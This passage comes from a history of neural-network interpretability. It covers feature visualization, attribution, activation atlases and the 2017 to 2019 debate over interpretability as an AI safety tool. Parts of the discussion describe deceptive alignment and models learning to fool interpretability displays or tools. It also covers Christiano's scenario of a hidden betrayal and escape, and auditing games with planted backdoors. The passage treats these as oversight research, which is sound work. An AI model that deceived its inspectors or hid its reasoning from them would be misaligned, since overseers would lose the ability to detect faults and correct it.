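**Frequency penalties** discourage brightness from changing quickly between neighbouring pixels. One common penalty adds up the differences between neighbours. A flickering row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 gets a penalty of 3, while a row with an ordinary edge, 0, 0, 1, 1, gets a penalty of 1. The method therefore discourages real edges as well as noise. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect and the same drawback.

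**Random transformations** move the image a little before each step. A pattern of static may work only when it lines up with the network's grid of detectors, but a picture of an ear still works when it is a few pixels to the left. For most of their images, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 steps, and before each one they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again.

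**Learned priors** use a second network, trained on real photographs, to generate images. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), this generator turns a list of 4,096 numbers into an image. The computer adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels, so it searches only among images the generator can make. This produced the most realistic feature visualizations of the time.

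The images' realism makes them harder to interpret, since a convincing detail may come from the generator rather than the network under study. Nguyen and colleagues, three of the method's inventors, acknowledged this risk but had some evidence against it. When they trained a classifier on photographs with the colour channels swapped, the generated images came out in the swapped colours. The test shows that the generator does not determine everything, but it cannot establish where any particular detail came from. The researchers also noted that accuracy scores or heatmaps might not reveal a bug like the swapped channels.

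The Google group's main technical contribution was different. An image is a sum of waves, from coarse ones that cross the whole picture to fine ones that change every few pixels. Instead of adjusting pixels, the computer can adjust the strengths of the waves:

$$x = \sum_k s_k\, c_k\, w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is a wave, $c_k$ is the number the computer adjusts, and $s_k$ is a fixed scale, large for coarse waves and small for fine ones. If the scales are 10 and 0.1, raising $c_k$ by 1 adds 10 units of a coarse wave but 0.1 units of a fine one. With this method, called the Fourier parameterization, broad shapes therefore develop faster than static. The group treated colours in a similar way, because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together.

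The new parameterization still allows every image that was possible before, and the best image is the same. But gradient ascent usually stops at a local peak, where no small change helps, and the peak it reaches depends on its route. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains that changing the parameterization makes some peaks easier to reach than others. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether their method only sped up the search or also acted as a regularizer. They found that it produced much better pictures, though they said a really fair comparison was hard.

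Even a clear picture doesn't show which of its parts matter to a single neuron. The 2018 article offers a partial solution, which is to let pixels become transparent. At each step the computer puts a new random background behind the image, and it maximizes

$$\text{activation} \times (1 - \text{average opacity})$$

Suppose an image has an activation of 10 and an average opacity of 0.9. Multiplying the activation by one minus the opacity gives 10 × 0.1 = 1. If making the unimportant areas transparent lowers the activation to 8 and the average opacity to 0.4, the result rises to 8 × 0.6 = 4.8. The neuron responds most to the areas that remain opaque.

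A feature visualization reflects the researchers' choices as well as the network. Researchers can reasonably use one as a hypothesis about a neuron and then test it on photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) questioned how reliable such pictures are.

### Neurons with several meanings

Nguyen and colleagues observed that gradient ascent from different random images often leads to similar results. The similar results from the nine starts in 2009 were therefore weaker evidence than they seemed. They showed that one pattern was easy to find, but the neuron might have responded just as strongly to others.

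Researchers tried several ways to find the others. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), they sorted training photographs into groups and started a separate search from the average of each group. The 2017 *Distill* article has a simpler method, which makes several images of the same neuron at once and rewards them for being different. For each image, the computer first calculates how strongly every pair of channels is active in the same places:

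$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} a_{x,y,i}\; a_{x,y,j}$$

Here $a_{x,y,i}$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $(x,y)$. Because the sum runs over all positions, the table $G$ records texture and style but not layout. The diversity term then compares the tables for every pair of images $m$ and $n$:

$$C = -\sum_{m}\sum_{n\neq m}\frac{G_m\cdot G_n}{\|G_m\|\,\|G_n\|}$$

The fraction is 1 when two tables have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. Because of the minus sign, the computer can raise $C$ by making the images less alike while keeping the neuron's activation high.

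For one neuron, the ordinary picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Some of the diverse pictures had no eyes, and one had edges that curved the other way. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that the neuron responded mostly to fur texture. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another neuron responded to several kinds of ball.

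A third neuron responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. *Building Blocks* calls neurons like this "poly-semantic". Unlike a neuron for golf balls and footballs, it has no single obvious meaning. Anyone who saw only the cat picture would label the neuron a cat detector and misunderstand what the network was doing when the neuron responded to a car. This is a serious problem for checking a network one neuron at a time, because an auditor cannot be sure of having found all of a neuron's meanings.

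The diversity term can also mislead, because it sometimes adds irrelevant details, such as extra eyes, to make the images different. An unexpected object in one image therefore does not prove that the neuron responds to it. The three researchers showed photographs next to the diverse images, which gives some protection against this mistake.

They concluded that single neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network. One alternative is a combination of neurons, which they described as a direction in the space of all possible activations. For example, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produced a picture of a black and white mosaic. Random combinations often seemed meaningful too, though less often than single neurons did. They had "almost no clue" which combinations to choose.

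### Several tools on one photograph

Feature visualization gives some idea of what a network detects but not of how the network uses that information. *Building Blocks* addressed this by combining visualizations with attribution. Its main example is a photograph of a Labrador puppy next to a kitten.

The displays begin with what Olah and colleagues called a semantic dictionary. For a chosen position in the photograph, it lists the neurons in order of activation, each with its feature visualization. A user who points at the puppy's head may see pictures of a floppy ear, a dog's snout and fur. The researchers preferred pictures to words because words lose detail. For example, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the ears' length, droopiness and surroundings.

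The next display shows how much each detector contributed to a label. Channel attribution adds up the neurons' shares, each still activation times gradient, over every position:

$$\text{share of channel } k = \sum_{x,y} a_{x,y,k}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_{x,y,k}}$$

$S$ is the score for the label. If a floppy-ear channel has activations of 4 and 2 at two positions and 0 elsewhere, and the gradient is 0.5 at both, its share is 2 + 1 = 3. A user can compare a channel's shares for "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". The same calculation works between hidden layers, so the user can also find which earlier channels contributed to the floppy-ear channel.

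An ordinary saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced a classification, but not which of the network's detectors responded to them. Olah and colleagues objected that single pixels are too far removed from ideas like "Labrador retriever" to be good units of explanation, and that a map covers only one label at a time. They applied attribution to hidden layers instead of pixels, so that part of an output could be attributed to a feature such as a floppy ear.

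Channel attribution has the opposite weakness, since it adds up all the positions and so loses track of where things are. Keeping every neuron separate would avoid this, but nobody can read tens of thousands of entries. The researchers therefore grouped neurons with matrix factorization, a standard mathematical technique. They arranged the activations in a table, $A$, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and looked for a few groups that nearly reproduce it:

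$$A_{pk} \approx \sum_g L_{pg}\, D_{gk}, \qquad L, D \ge 0$$

$L_{pg}$ is the strength of group $g$ at position $p$, and $D_{gk}$ is the amount of channel $k$ in that group. Suppose an ear channel and a fur channel have activations of 4 and 2 at one position, 2 and 1 at another, and 0 and 0 at a third. One group with ear and fur amounts of 2 and 1, at strengths 2, 1 and 0, reproduces these activations exactly. Real activations don't fit this exactly, so the computer looks for the groups with the smallest error. For the Labrador photograph, a small set of groups replaced an unmanageable number of neurons.

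Each set of groups applies to only one photograph and depends on what the user wants to preserve. Groups chosen to reproduce the activations show what the network detected, while groups chosen to reproduce the attributions show what led to its answer. Grouping by activations could hide a weakly active neuron that has a large effect on the answer. An ordinary user wants this simplification, but a safety auditor may be looking for a small detail that it leaves out. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that any grouping loses information, and that understanding the many channels with slight effects on the output would take hours.

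### How far to trust the displays

*Building Blocks* has a section on whether its displays are trustworthy. One of the two main worries is whether a neuron means the same thing in different images and whether its picture shows that meaning correctly. Olah and colleagues reported that many of GoogLeNet's neurons had passed several checks. They had made the pictures without a learned prior, so that the content came from the neuron, and had looked at photographs that activated the neuron to different degrees. Other neurons had no clear meaning or had more than one.

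They had also chosen GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though they did not yet know why. Success on this network is therefore weak evidence that the displays would work as well on others. The researchers supplied code for anyone who wanted to try.

The other worry was attribution. By March 2018 several papers had found faults in existing methods, including the shift test by Kindermans and colleagues. Inputs can also interact, so that each input's attribution depends on the order in which the inputs change, as in the earlier example of a network that outputs the smaller of two numbers. Olah and colleagues argued that this was not a concern between adjacent layers, whose relation is almost a weighted sum. Across more layers, they had found attribution from high-level features to the output much more consistent than attribution to the pixels. They reported this from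 experience and gave no measurements.

*Building Blocks* calls its displays speculative and states that a good one should not lead users to false conclusions about the model. DARPA's programme would have tested whether the displays misled users, but the paper relies on worked examples.

### Safety beside fairness

The same section says trust matters because the stakes can be high, "as in safety and fairness", and because people might use the displays to train a model on its reasoning. The model could then learn to look right in the display without being right. The article's last sentence, which expresses hope for "fair, safe, and aligned AI systems", likewise puts fairness next to alignment.

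In the acknowledgements, Olah and colleagues thank Amodei, Christiano, Tom Brown, Catherine Olsson, Daniel Dewey and Ajeya Cotra for conversations about safety. Dewey had co-written the 2015 research priorities, and Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy. Brown, Amodei and Christiano had co-written a 2017 paper on training AI systems from human feedback, which *Building Blocks* cites. This is good evidence that at least some of the seven authors had discussed the safety case with people who worked on it, but not that the case led them to start their research. Mordvintsev had built the first displays in 2015, and the acknowledgements do not date the conversations.

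Later work on feature visualization mentioned safety just as briefly. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, published in *Distill* four months later, continues the group's earlier work and presents its methods as tools for visualization and art. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues mentions "safe, transparent, and fair AI" once, in a list of future directions.

Technique is not a good way to separate alignment research from explainability either. *Feature Visualization* had described the field as two threads, feature visualization and attribution, and *Building Blocks* uses both. If the first counted as alignment research and the second as explainability, the article would belong to both categories. The two techniques had also appeared together in a 2013 paper, in which Simonyan and colleagues introduced their saliency maps alongside images made to maximize a label's score.

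## The safety case for interpretability and the objections to it, 2017 to 2019

*Building Blocks* contains only a few sentences on safety. Between 2017 and 2019, people working on AI safety explained in more detail how they would use tools for looking inside a network. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, published the fullest explanation in November 2019 after long discussions with Chris Olah, and other researchers questioned it in the comments.

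### Krakovna, Christiano and DeepMind

Victoria Krakovna's talk at the 2017 NIPS symposium was an early attempt to make the safety case for interpretability. In a summary of the talk, part of a conference report that the Future of Life Institute republished, she wrote that understanding a system better could help ensure that safe behaviour carries over to new situations and help people find the causes of unsafe behaviour. In her off-switch example, researchers would want to know whether an agent represents its off-switch, and also whether it uses that representation in its decisions. The representation may be harmless in itself, since the agent could need it to avoid bumping into the switch. Krakovna also wanted to find representations of irreversible states, such as "broken" or "stuck", which would help with side effects and safe exploration.

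Existing tools were not well suited to this, because researchers mostly studied what networks represent by making pictures, and Krakovna pointed out that concepts relevant to safety are often hard to picture. Feature visualization can produce an image of a floppy ear, but it is unclear what image would represent "irreversible". She also saw a safety use for attribution, which explains single decisions and might show that an agent was relying on quirks of its training environment. People more often justified attribution by the needs of users.

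She thought safety could help interpretability researchers in return, since they still disagreed about how to define interpretability. People want to understand AI systems partly because the systems make mistakes. From a safety perspective, she suggested, one could define interpretability as the kind of understanding that helps ensure safety. A heatmap that satisfies its users but prevents no accidents would then not count as interpretability. DARPA's programme, by contrast, measured users' satisfaction as one sign of success.

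Paul Christiano came to interpretability through the problem of rare disasters. In a post of 1 February 2018, he argued that a powerful system has to do more than perform well on average, because one bad failure could cause irreversible damage. He thought this problem was one of the most likely reasons prosaic alignment might be impossible. He worried most about malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to cause harm rather than making a mistake.

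Christiano discussed three kinds of technique: adversarial training, verification and transparency. In adversarial training, someone searches for inputs that make the system fail, and developers train the system on them. But some failures may take too long to find. If finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds, as he supposed, the 10th takes about 17 minutes and the 30th about 34 years, and the system may encounter the 30th in the real world long before then. Verification would prove that no input leads to disaster, but someone would first have to specify exactly what counts as a disaster. The remaining technique was transparency, by which he meant looking inside a model to see what it is thinking.

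His argument for transparency relies on the fact that training changes the weights only to improve performance on the training examples. A part of the network that never does anything on those examples therefore cannot become intelligent. A clever betrayal requires intelligence, so the part that would carry it out must be active during training, even if only to check whether the right moment has come. Inspectors could look for that part while the model handles ordinary examples, without having to guess the rare input that would trigger the betrayal.

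Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematics problems. The aliens might conclude from behaviour alone that these humans always do as they are asked. If they could look inside the humans' heads, they might discover that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would act very differently if they saw a chance to escape. He called the example exotic and warned that the reasoning behind it was subtle and easy to get wrong. One commenter objected that transparency tools could make a model safer but could not guarantee its safety, because nobody could show that they reveal every failure in a form people understand.

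Christiano cited *Feature Visualization* and the 2013 saliency-map paper by Simonyan and colleagues as examples of transparency research. Neither is about AI risk. If work counts as alignment research when alignment researchers use it, both papers arguably qualified by early 2018. The case is weak, though, because Christiano said he did not work in the area and was writing as an outsider.

That September, Krakovna (Vika on LessWrong) announced a new blog by DeepMind's safety researchers in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (2018). In the blog's first article, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification means giving a system the right goal, and robustness means that it stays safe in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. Assurance means that people can monitor and control the system while it runs, and Ortega and Maini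 included interpretability as a way to monitor it. Mallah's 2017 landscape had classified interpretability similarly. Christiano was more ambitious and hoped transparency would help rule out the worst failures in advance.

### Auditing a model before release

By late 2019 Olah had moved from Google Brain to OpenAI, where he led a group called the Clarity team. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) described four ways Olah thought interpretability could help, in order of importance: auditing models, designing them deliberately, giving feedback on how they reach their answers, and using them as microscopes. Hubinger stressed that the text was his own interpretation, but Olah commented that it was "a pretty accurate description" of his present views. It is therefore good evidence of what Olah thought in 2019, though not of why he had started the research years before.

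In an audit, developers would use every available tool to check what a model had learned before releasing it. If they found that it had learned a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, they could discard it and train another. Hubinger called this a mulligan, the golf term for replaying a bad shot. Ideally, the audits would continue throughout development as the models became more capable.

This plan assumes that the tools can reveal a fault, that the auditors will recognise it, and that the model is not working against them. Hubinger made an explicit exception for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because that helps it pursue other aims later. Such a model might also try to mislead the interpretability tools. The exception covers the models that most need an audit, since tests of behaviour would not expose them either. Hubinger expected audits to help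 quite a lot with more ordinary faults, such as a model that has learned the wrong thing but is not deceptive.

The Clarity team measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher secretly changes a network, for example so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher must then work out exactly what changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the images the network gets wrong. Olah hoped that a team that could do this reliably would also be better at catching alignment problems.

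The game gave transparency a test that a team can fail, which the earlier research agendas had lacked. It is still easier than a real audit in some ways. The auditor knows there is a fault to find, and because a person planted it, it probably has a short description. An altered image classifier also does nothing to hide the alteration. Other teams later played auditing games with language models, including some models trained to conceal things.

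Ben Pace, who helped run the forum where the post appeared, doubted that increases in transparency would make a system secure. He compared the problem to inheriting a large program that nobody designed to be secure. Programmers usually find such a program very hard to secure, even when they can read all of its code. He asked Olah's team to explain how optimisation enters a system, and how people could find it in a transparent system and remove it with reasonable effort. He added that he was a layman in machine learning and that the question was not easy.

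Nobody from the team answered Pace in that thread. The closest thing to a reply was Hubinger's remark to someone else that transparency would probably raise the chance of alignment, though it was still unclear by how much. That is a much weaker claim than the one Pace was asking about. An auditor who finds 99 of a model's 100 accidental faults has made it a lot safer, but the same audit may achieve very little if an intelligent adversary can choose which fault to exploit.

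### Deliberate design and the worry about capabilities

Olah also thought interpretability could make AI safer by changing how people build models. Machine-learning researchers mostly tried many techniques and kept whatever scored best on standard tests. With better tools, they might learn why a model worked and design the next one deliberately, and this understanding would also tell them more about how it could fail. Olah expected attitudes to change as well. Someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what to worry about in a bigger bridge, but after seeing an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they would notice if nobody had done so for the next one.

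The obvious objection is that this would make AI more capable sooner, leaving less time for safety work. Olah agreed that it probably would, but bet that the benefits would outweigh the harm. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he thought the outcome depended on whether deliberate design would win out over automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which software tries out many network designs. If deliberate design won, progress would speed up, but the people making it would understand their models. If it lost, interpretability would not speed up progress, and researchers could still use it to audit models.

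The commenter Raemon thought this left out an intermediate case, in which opaque methods can never produce general intelligence and partial understanding is enough to build it but not to align it. Hubinger replied that evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search, so opaque methods could probably do it too, though perhaps with more difficulty. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who edited a newsletter on alignment, thought the direct effect of understanding systems better was to let people build useful ones that did what they wanted, while Raemon's worry needed more assumptions about what kinds of system were possible and how close the field was to them. Shah added that if capable but unsafe systems always come first, alignment has no chance unless researchers leap past that stage or work in secret.

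Steven Byrnes thought people were confusing understanding the weights and activations of a trained model with understanding why a certain architecture or training method works well. He considered the first kind of understanding great for safety. He thought the second kind did a lot for capabilities and not much for safety, and that the field would make progress on it anyway. He thought researchers would not necessarily pursue the first kind unless people like Olah made it a priority.

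Olah answered that many people expect understanding trained models to lead to better architectures. Researchers learn little more from a typical experiment than whether performance went up or down, and they might learn far more by examining the model. In GoogLeNet, for example, the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in one place, which suggests that adding neurons there might make the network better at judging curved surfaces. But Olah admitted that he did not know how helpful such hints were. His team had spent a lot of time arriving at one, while someone else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

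He took this gap as a reason not to worry yet, and said he would be more cautious if interpretability already seemed to be speeding up capabilities. The gap also meant that his second route, deliberate design, was a long way from working. In 2018 Olah had asked researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all of them wanted to learn from it how to improve their models. He concluded that the field would grow much faster once it could offer that, which is also when it would begin to help capabilities. Byrnes's distinction is useful for deciding what to study, but it would not have separated the results.

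### Feedback on how a model reaches its answers

The third route came from the passage in *Building Blocks* about training models to be right for the right reasons. People who judge only a model's outputs can miss a problem that does not show up during training. Olah compared the remedy to asking students to show their work. In practice, developers could add a penalty for bad reasoning to the quantity that training minimises:

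$$\text{total loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{penalty from inspection}$$

The task loss measures mistakes on the training examples, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the inspectors' penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers and $\lambda = 1$, that a model can take a shortcut with a task loss of 1. The inspectors object to the shortcut and add a penalty of 2, for a total of 3. Sound reasoning has a task loss of 1.5 and no penalty, so training pushes the model toward sound reasoning. But if the model can take the shortcut in a way that looks fine on the inspectors' display, there is no penalty, the total is only 1, and training pushes the model toward the hidden shortcut instead.

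*Building Blocks* had warned about this danger, and Hubinger accepted that the method could produce models that only look transparent. He still saw a large benefit in steering training away from models that nobody could interpret. He connected this approach to informed oversight, the problem of an overseer who does not know enough to tell whether work is good. The Clarity team was working on what it called model diffing, a systematic way to identify which concepts differ between two models. An overseer could use it to follow how a model changed during training, which might reveal that the model was coming to look transparent without being so.

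Christiano had been more cautious in 2018, warning that many rounds of finding failures and training them away might remove only the failures people can understand. He said that developers with any doubts about their tools should treat the discovery of one potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay that Hubinger's argument draws on, gives two further reasons for doubt. Adding a standard of acceptable behaviour to the training loss ensures only that the model meets it on average, in conditions like those of training. A model that makes plans internally may also pursue an objective different from the one that training rewards, a problem known as inner alignment.

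This route also conflicts with auditing. If developers use a tool to train a model, the model may have adapted to it, so a clean result from that tool in the final audit is weaker evidence. A careful developer would have to keep some tools out of training.

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to these forums, objected that the plan seemed very inefficient. He thought it amounted to "programming by nudging", in which a person would read the network as code, complain about a part of it, let training alter the code slightly and read it again. He asked why this would be better than starting with random code and changing it a little at a time, and wondered whether Olah was assuming future training methods that learned from much less feedback. Gabriel Goh, who worked on the Clarity team, replied to Wei Dai's other questions but not to this objection.

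### Microscopes instead of agents

Olah thought that, given the dangers, the AI safety community had accepted too readily that people must build advanced agents, meaning systems that take actions in the world. Developers could instead train a model only to make predictions, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned about the world, and let people act on that knowledge. He called this a microscope AI. His example was Google Translate. People normally use it for its translations, but with the right interface a linguist could study everything it has implicitly learned about languages.

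This requires far better tools than auditing does, because the user has to extract knowledge nobody had before. It also requires developers to hold back from building agents. Olah mostly agreed that agents would be more competitive, so he was mainly betting on the other routes, though he still had a little hope that the field might turn away from agents. Hubinger added that a group of developers with a large enough lead might be able to keep to microscopes for some time while it worked out how to align agents.

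Several commenters asked what made a microscope safe. The commenter Ofer observed that someone has to train it first, and that it is distinguished by how people use it afterwards. Olah thought that agents trained by reward raised a much wider range of accident concerns than models trained to predict. Byrnes thought the important feature was that a microscope does not consider the consequences of its own outputs, which rules out manipulation. He considered it an open question whether any training procedure would reliably produce such a model. A system with aims of its own might leave something in its memory designed to manipulate the people who examined it.

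Daniel Filan, a safety researcher who reviewed the post about a year later, suggested the game of go as a test. Programs stronger than any human had been freely available for a couple of years, and players had learned a lot from watching them play. As far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about go by looking inside the programs. He could not tell whether this was because people hadn't tried.

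### Reading a whole network

All four routes depend on how completely people can understand a network. Olah was unusual among safety researchers in thinking that very thorough understanding was possible. He imagined it as reverse compilation. A compiler turns readable code into machine instructions, and Olah hoped to turn a network back into readable code. He thought the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but that people willing to inspect every neuron could produce it and that it would be faithful to the network.

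Wei Dai asked what "faithful" meant. Because a network works with continuous values and ordinary code mostly works in discrete steps, he doubted that the code could give identical outputs, and he did not see how it could capture everything important either. He also asked whether anyone had tried the idea on a toy network of perhaps 100 neurons.

Goh replied that faithfulness was a matter of degree. Identical outputs are nearly impossible, because computers round numbers in unpredictable ways. As a working definition, he proposed that the readable network should be able to replace the original without affecting final accuracy. The team could round weights and delete those that made no difference to accuracy, but it was not interested in readable approximations. On continuous numbers, he wrote that people already understand numerical algorithms, including some for processing images. He added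 that the team was trying the method on a fairly sophisticated vision model and making progress.

Rudin's objection to explanations that imitate a black box largely doesn't apply to Goh's position, because his readable version would replace the original instead of being used alongside it. But equal accuracy is a weak test of whether two networks do the same thing. Two classifiers that each get 90 out of 100 images right may make entirely different mistakes, and so disagree on 20 images. A safety auditor also cares about behaviour too rare to affect accuracy. If a network misbehaves on one input in a million, a replacement without the fault will seem just as accurate, and someone who studies the replacement will not learn about the fault.

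### A curve of interpretability against capability

Olah did not expect interpretability to get steadily harder as models improved. He liked to draw a curve that falls, rises and falls again:

| Capability of the model | Interpretability | Olah's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Very simple, such as a linear formula | High | People can read the coefficients directly |
| Somewhat stronger | Low | The model lacks the capacity for the concepts it needs and relies on confused versions of them |
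| Approaching human level | Rising | The concepts become clearer and closer to human ones |
| Well beyond human level | Falling | The concepts are still precise but increasingly alien |

If the curve is right, interpretability should be useful up to the first AGI systems, though perhaps not far beyond them. That would help most if AI improves gradually, because people would have time to work with understandable systems before the alien ones arrive. Hubinger suspected that the curve falls at the end because of the limits of human inspectors. With help from AI systems, people might continue to understand more capable models, much as Christiano had hoped.

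The evidence for the curve was slight. Olah had found that stronger models tended to have clearer concepts, and gave the example of GoogLeNet, which was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older image classifier. But GoogLeNet may not be typical, since *Building Blocks* chose it for its unusually meaningful neurons. Both networks are also well below human level at everything except labelling pictures. When Ofer asked where the go program AlphaGo Zero would fall on the curve, Olah said he could only speculate. He thought it must have concepts that human players lack, and hoped that people could learn them from it with effort. He had already learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart by studying image classifiers.

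Filan thought the strongest argument against the whole programme was that it might not be tractable. A network's concepts may be easy to understand but hard to find inside the network. Humans easily understand one another's concepts, for example, but neuroscientists struggle to find them in the wiring of the brain. He also pointed to the strange images that feature visualization produces without constraints, which suggested to him that researchers did not really know what the neurons represented. Olah's team had by then published its first circuits articles, and Filan accepted that they showed something about the insides of networks. But the research had relied on people inspecting neurons and weights by hand, which he did not expect to work for much larger models.

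Most of the published successes were with image classifiers. Olah said that critics usually accepted these results but doubted that his approach would work on models that used language, made plans, learned from reward or were much bigger. He found the concern reasonable, though more so for some of these models than for others, and could imagine the research getting stuck. But he recalled that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to understand vision models properly, and he felt that the critics risked moving the goalposts. Amodei, who had worked with him at Google and OpenAI, later gave a similar account, saying the conventional wisdom had been that neural networks were inscrutable black boxes. Olah's point is a fair warning against early pessimism, but it is not much evidence about language models, because the critics doubted his approach on the grounds that those models are different.

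### Shah's case for ordinary engineering

Rohin Shah had reached a similar view of the curve on his own. He discussed it with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, in mid-2019, before Hubinger published his post, and summarised the conversation in a special edition of his Alignment Newsletter in January 2020. He guessed that AI systems would become more interpretable as they began to use human concepts, and that even systems about ten times as intelligent as people would probably still use mostly understandable concepts. People could then have these systems oversee much stronger ones.

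Interpretability was a small part of Shah's optimism. He put the chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe at around 90%, even without extra effort from people concerned about the long-term future. This was mainly because he thought problems would appear in advance and machine-learning researchers would fix them, since nobody wants to build unaligned AI. He expected AI to improve gradually. If it improved in a sudden jump, he put the chance of disaster at 70%, though he was much less confident in that number.

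In another discussion around that time, a critic complained of a "wave of optimism" about transparency that nobody had thought through. Shah replied that transparency would probably disappoint anyone who expected a sudden jump or wanted a proof of safety. But if progress was gradual, Shah argued, ordinary engineering practice would tend to work well, and tools for seeing what a system is doing were an obvious part of it. The critic was willing to be more hopeful about using transparency to notice that a model was not aligned, but objected to people expecting it to solve alignment. One such proposal was to give human feedback on reverse-compiled networks, which the critic thought competitive pressure would make too expensive.

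This narrows the disagreement a good deal. For auditing, interpretability only has to reveal a problem, while for feedback on a model's reasoning it has to help fix one. Revealing a problem may not be enough if companies release the model anyway. Shah regarded that as a problem of social coordination that transparency could not solve. He has kept to the practical side of his argument. In an interview that Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah, by then head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, still described interpretability as something researchers can make progress on through repeated attempts now, before AI is powerful enough to take over.

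### Olah's motives and the group around Distill

Olah did not want alignment researchers to credit him with ideas that were new to them. He said the ideas were new to them because they came from a separate intellectual community, loosely gathered around *Distill*. Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had strongly influenced the idea of microscope AI, and Nick Cammarata had coined the term. Olah also warned that he spoke only for himself and that not everyone in this community shared his views, especially on safety and strategy.

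*Distill* was also part of Olah's plans. Hubinger wrote that Olah founded the journal so that researchers could get academic credit and build careers by explaining models instead of beating benchmarks. This fits what Carter and Olah said in 2017 about credit for interactive articles, though they had not mentioned safety then. Olah also wanted to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who were used to tracing connections through complicated living systems. By 2019, he saw a connection between the journal's success and AI safety. Its other editors and contributors may not have had safety in mind, and Olah's own warning is a good reason not to assume that they did.

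Pace remarked that people seemed to decide very differently whether to persist with a problem. Olah had made progress on understanding networks and saw no reason why it should stop, while Jessica Taylor, who had worked on MIRI's machine-learning agenda, had tried and made little progress. Olah agreed with this description of his optimism. He said that his first three years or so had included many dead ends, such as visualizing very small networks, and that he had needed about two more years to work out how to use DeepDream as a scientific tool. He added that he was "probably more motivated by aesthetics than optimism". He had been obsessed with what goes on inside neural networks for almost seven years, and found the partial answers beautiful.

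In this remark, Olah was explaining why he persisted with research that might fail, and he contrasted the beauty of the answers with his confidence of success. He did not say that safety was unimportant to him, and he had helped to write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* three years earlier. But his interest went back almost seven years, to about the beginning of 2013, well before that paper and any of the safety arguments described here. Curiosity may have come first, with the safety case developing alongside it. If so, the people who called his work alignment research and those who called it science were both partly right about his motives.

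## Activation atlases and the first circuits, 2019 to 2020

Hubinger's post of November 2019 made the safety case for Olah's research. Olah and his colleagues mostly left that case out of their own articles about the research. In March 2019 they published a map of what whole layers of GoogLeNet detect. A year later they traced how the network builds some of its detectors from simpler ones, and in June 2020 they described ten of those detectors at length. The work behind the 2020 articles began in 2018.

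### A map of one layer

*Building Blocks* had shown what GoogLeNet detects in one photograph at a time. In the *Distill* article *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong, Schubert and colleagues (2019) wanted an overview. They thought pictures of single neurons could not provide one, because a network mostly uses neurons in combination, much as English uses letters in words. There are far too many possible combinations to look at, so they collected the ones that real photographs produce. They made an activation atlas in six steps:

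1. Run a million training photographs through the network.
2. Pick one random position in each photograph and record the activations of all the layer's channels there. This gives a million lists of, for example, 512 numbers.
3. Plot each list as a dot on a flat map, using software that tries to keep similar lists close together.
4. Draw a grid over the map.
5. Average the lists that fall in each square.
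6. Make a feature visualization of each average, and label it with the class it most supports.

For the last step, the computer needs an image that produces a whole list of activations, not just one high activation. Carter and colleagues had it maximize

$$(h\cdot v)\,\cos(h,v)^n$$

Here $v$ is the average list, $h$ is the list the image produces, and the cosine is 1 when the two have the same proportions. Suppose a layer has two channels, $v$ is (1, 0) and $n$ is 1. An image that produces (3, 4) scores 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and one that produces (2.5, 0) scores 2.5 × 1 = 2.5. The computer therefore selects the second image, even though it activates the first channel less.

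The atlas of a middle layer runs from animal heads to fur, then to legs and feet, bare ground, beaches and open water. Concepts become more specific in the atlases of later layers. The areas that support "cabbage" contain vague textures in an early layer, leaves in a middle one, and leaves curled into balls in the last. The people in the atlas had fairly uniform skin colour, and Carter and colleagues suspected that this reflected the training photographs.

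An atlas shows only combinations that occur in the sampled photographs, and averaging can hide some of them. The layout also depends on the software's settings, so it is hard to learn much by comparing the atlases of two similar networks. Carter and colleagues acknowledged the sampling problem and the difficulty of comparison.

### Noodles, baseballs and sharks

Carter and colleagues also made atlases that compared two labels, with activations favouring one label on the left and those favouring the other on the right. The atlas comparing "frying pan" with "wok" showed something like noodles on the wok side, and the one comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark" showed something like a baseball on the shark side. The researchers concluded that one detector responded to both a baseball's red stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

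Carter and colleagues tested these ideas by pasting small pictures into photographs. When they added a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top label became "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it became "baseball". Adding noodles to the corner of a photograph of a frying pan lowered the original label's score less. They suspected that the training photographs showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans.

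The two faults have different causes. The network had learned a real correlation between noodles and woks, but noodles are not what makes a pan a wok. The husky classifier relied on snow in the same way. Baseballs have nothing to do with sharks, and that fault arose because the network used one detector for two things that look alike.

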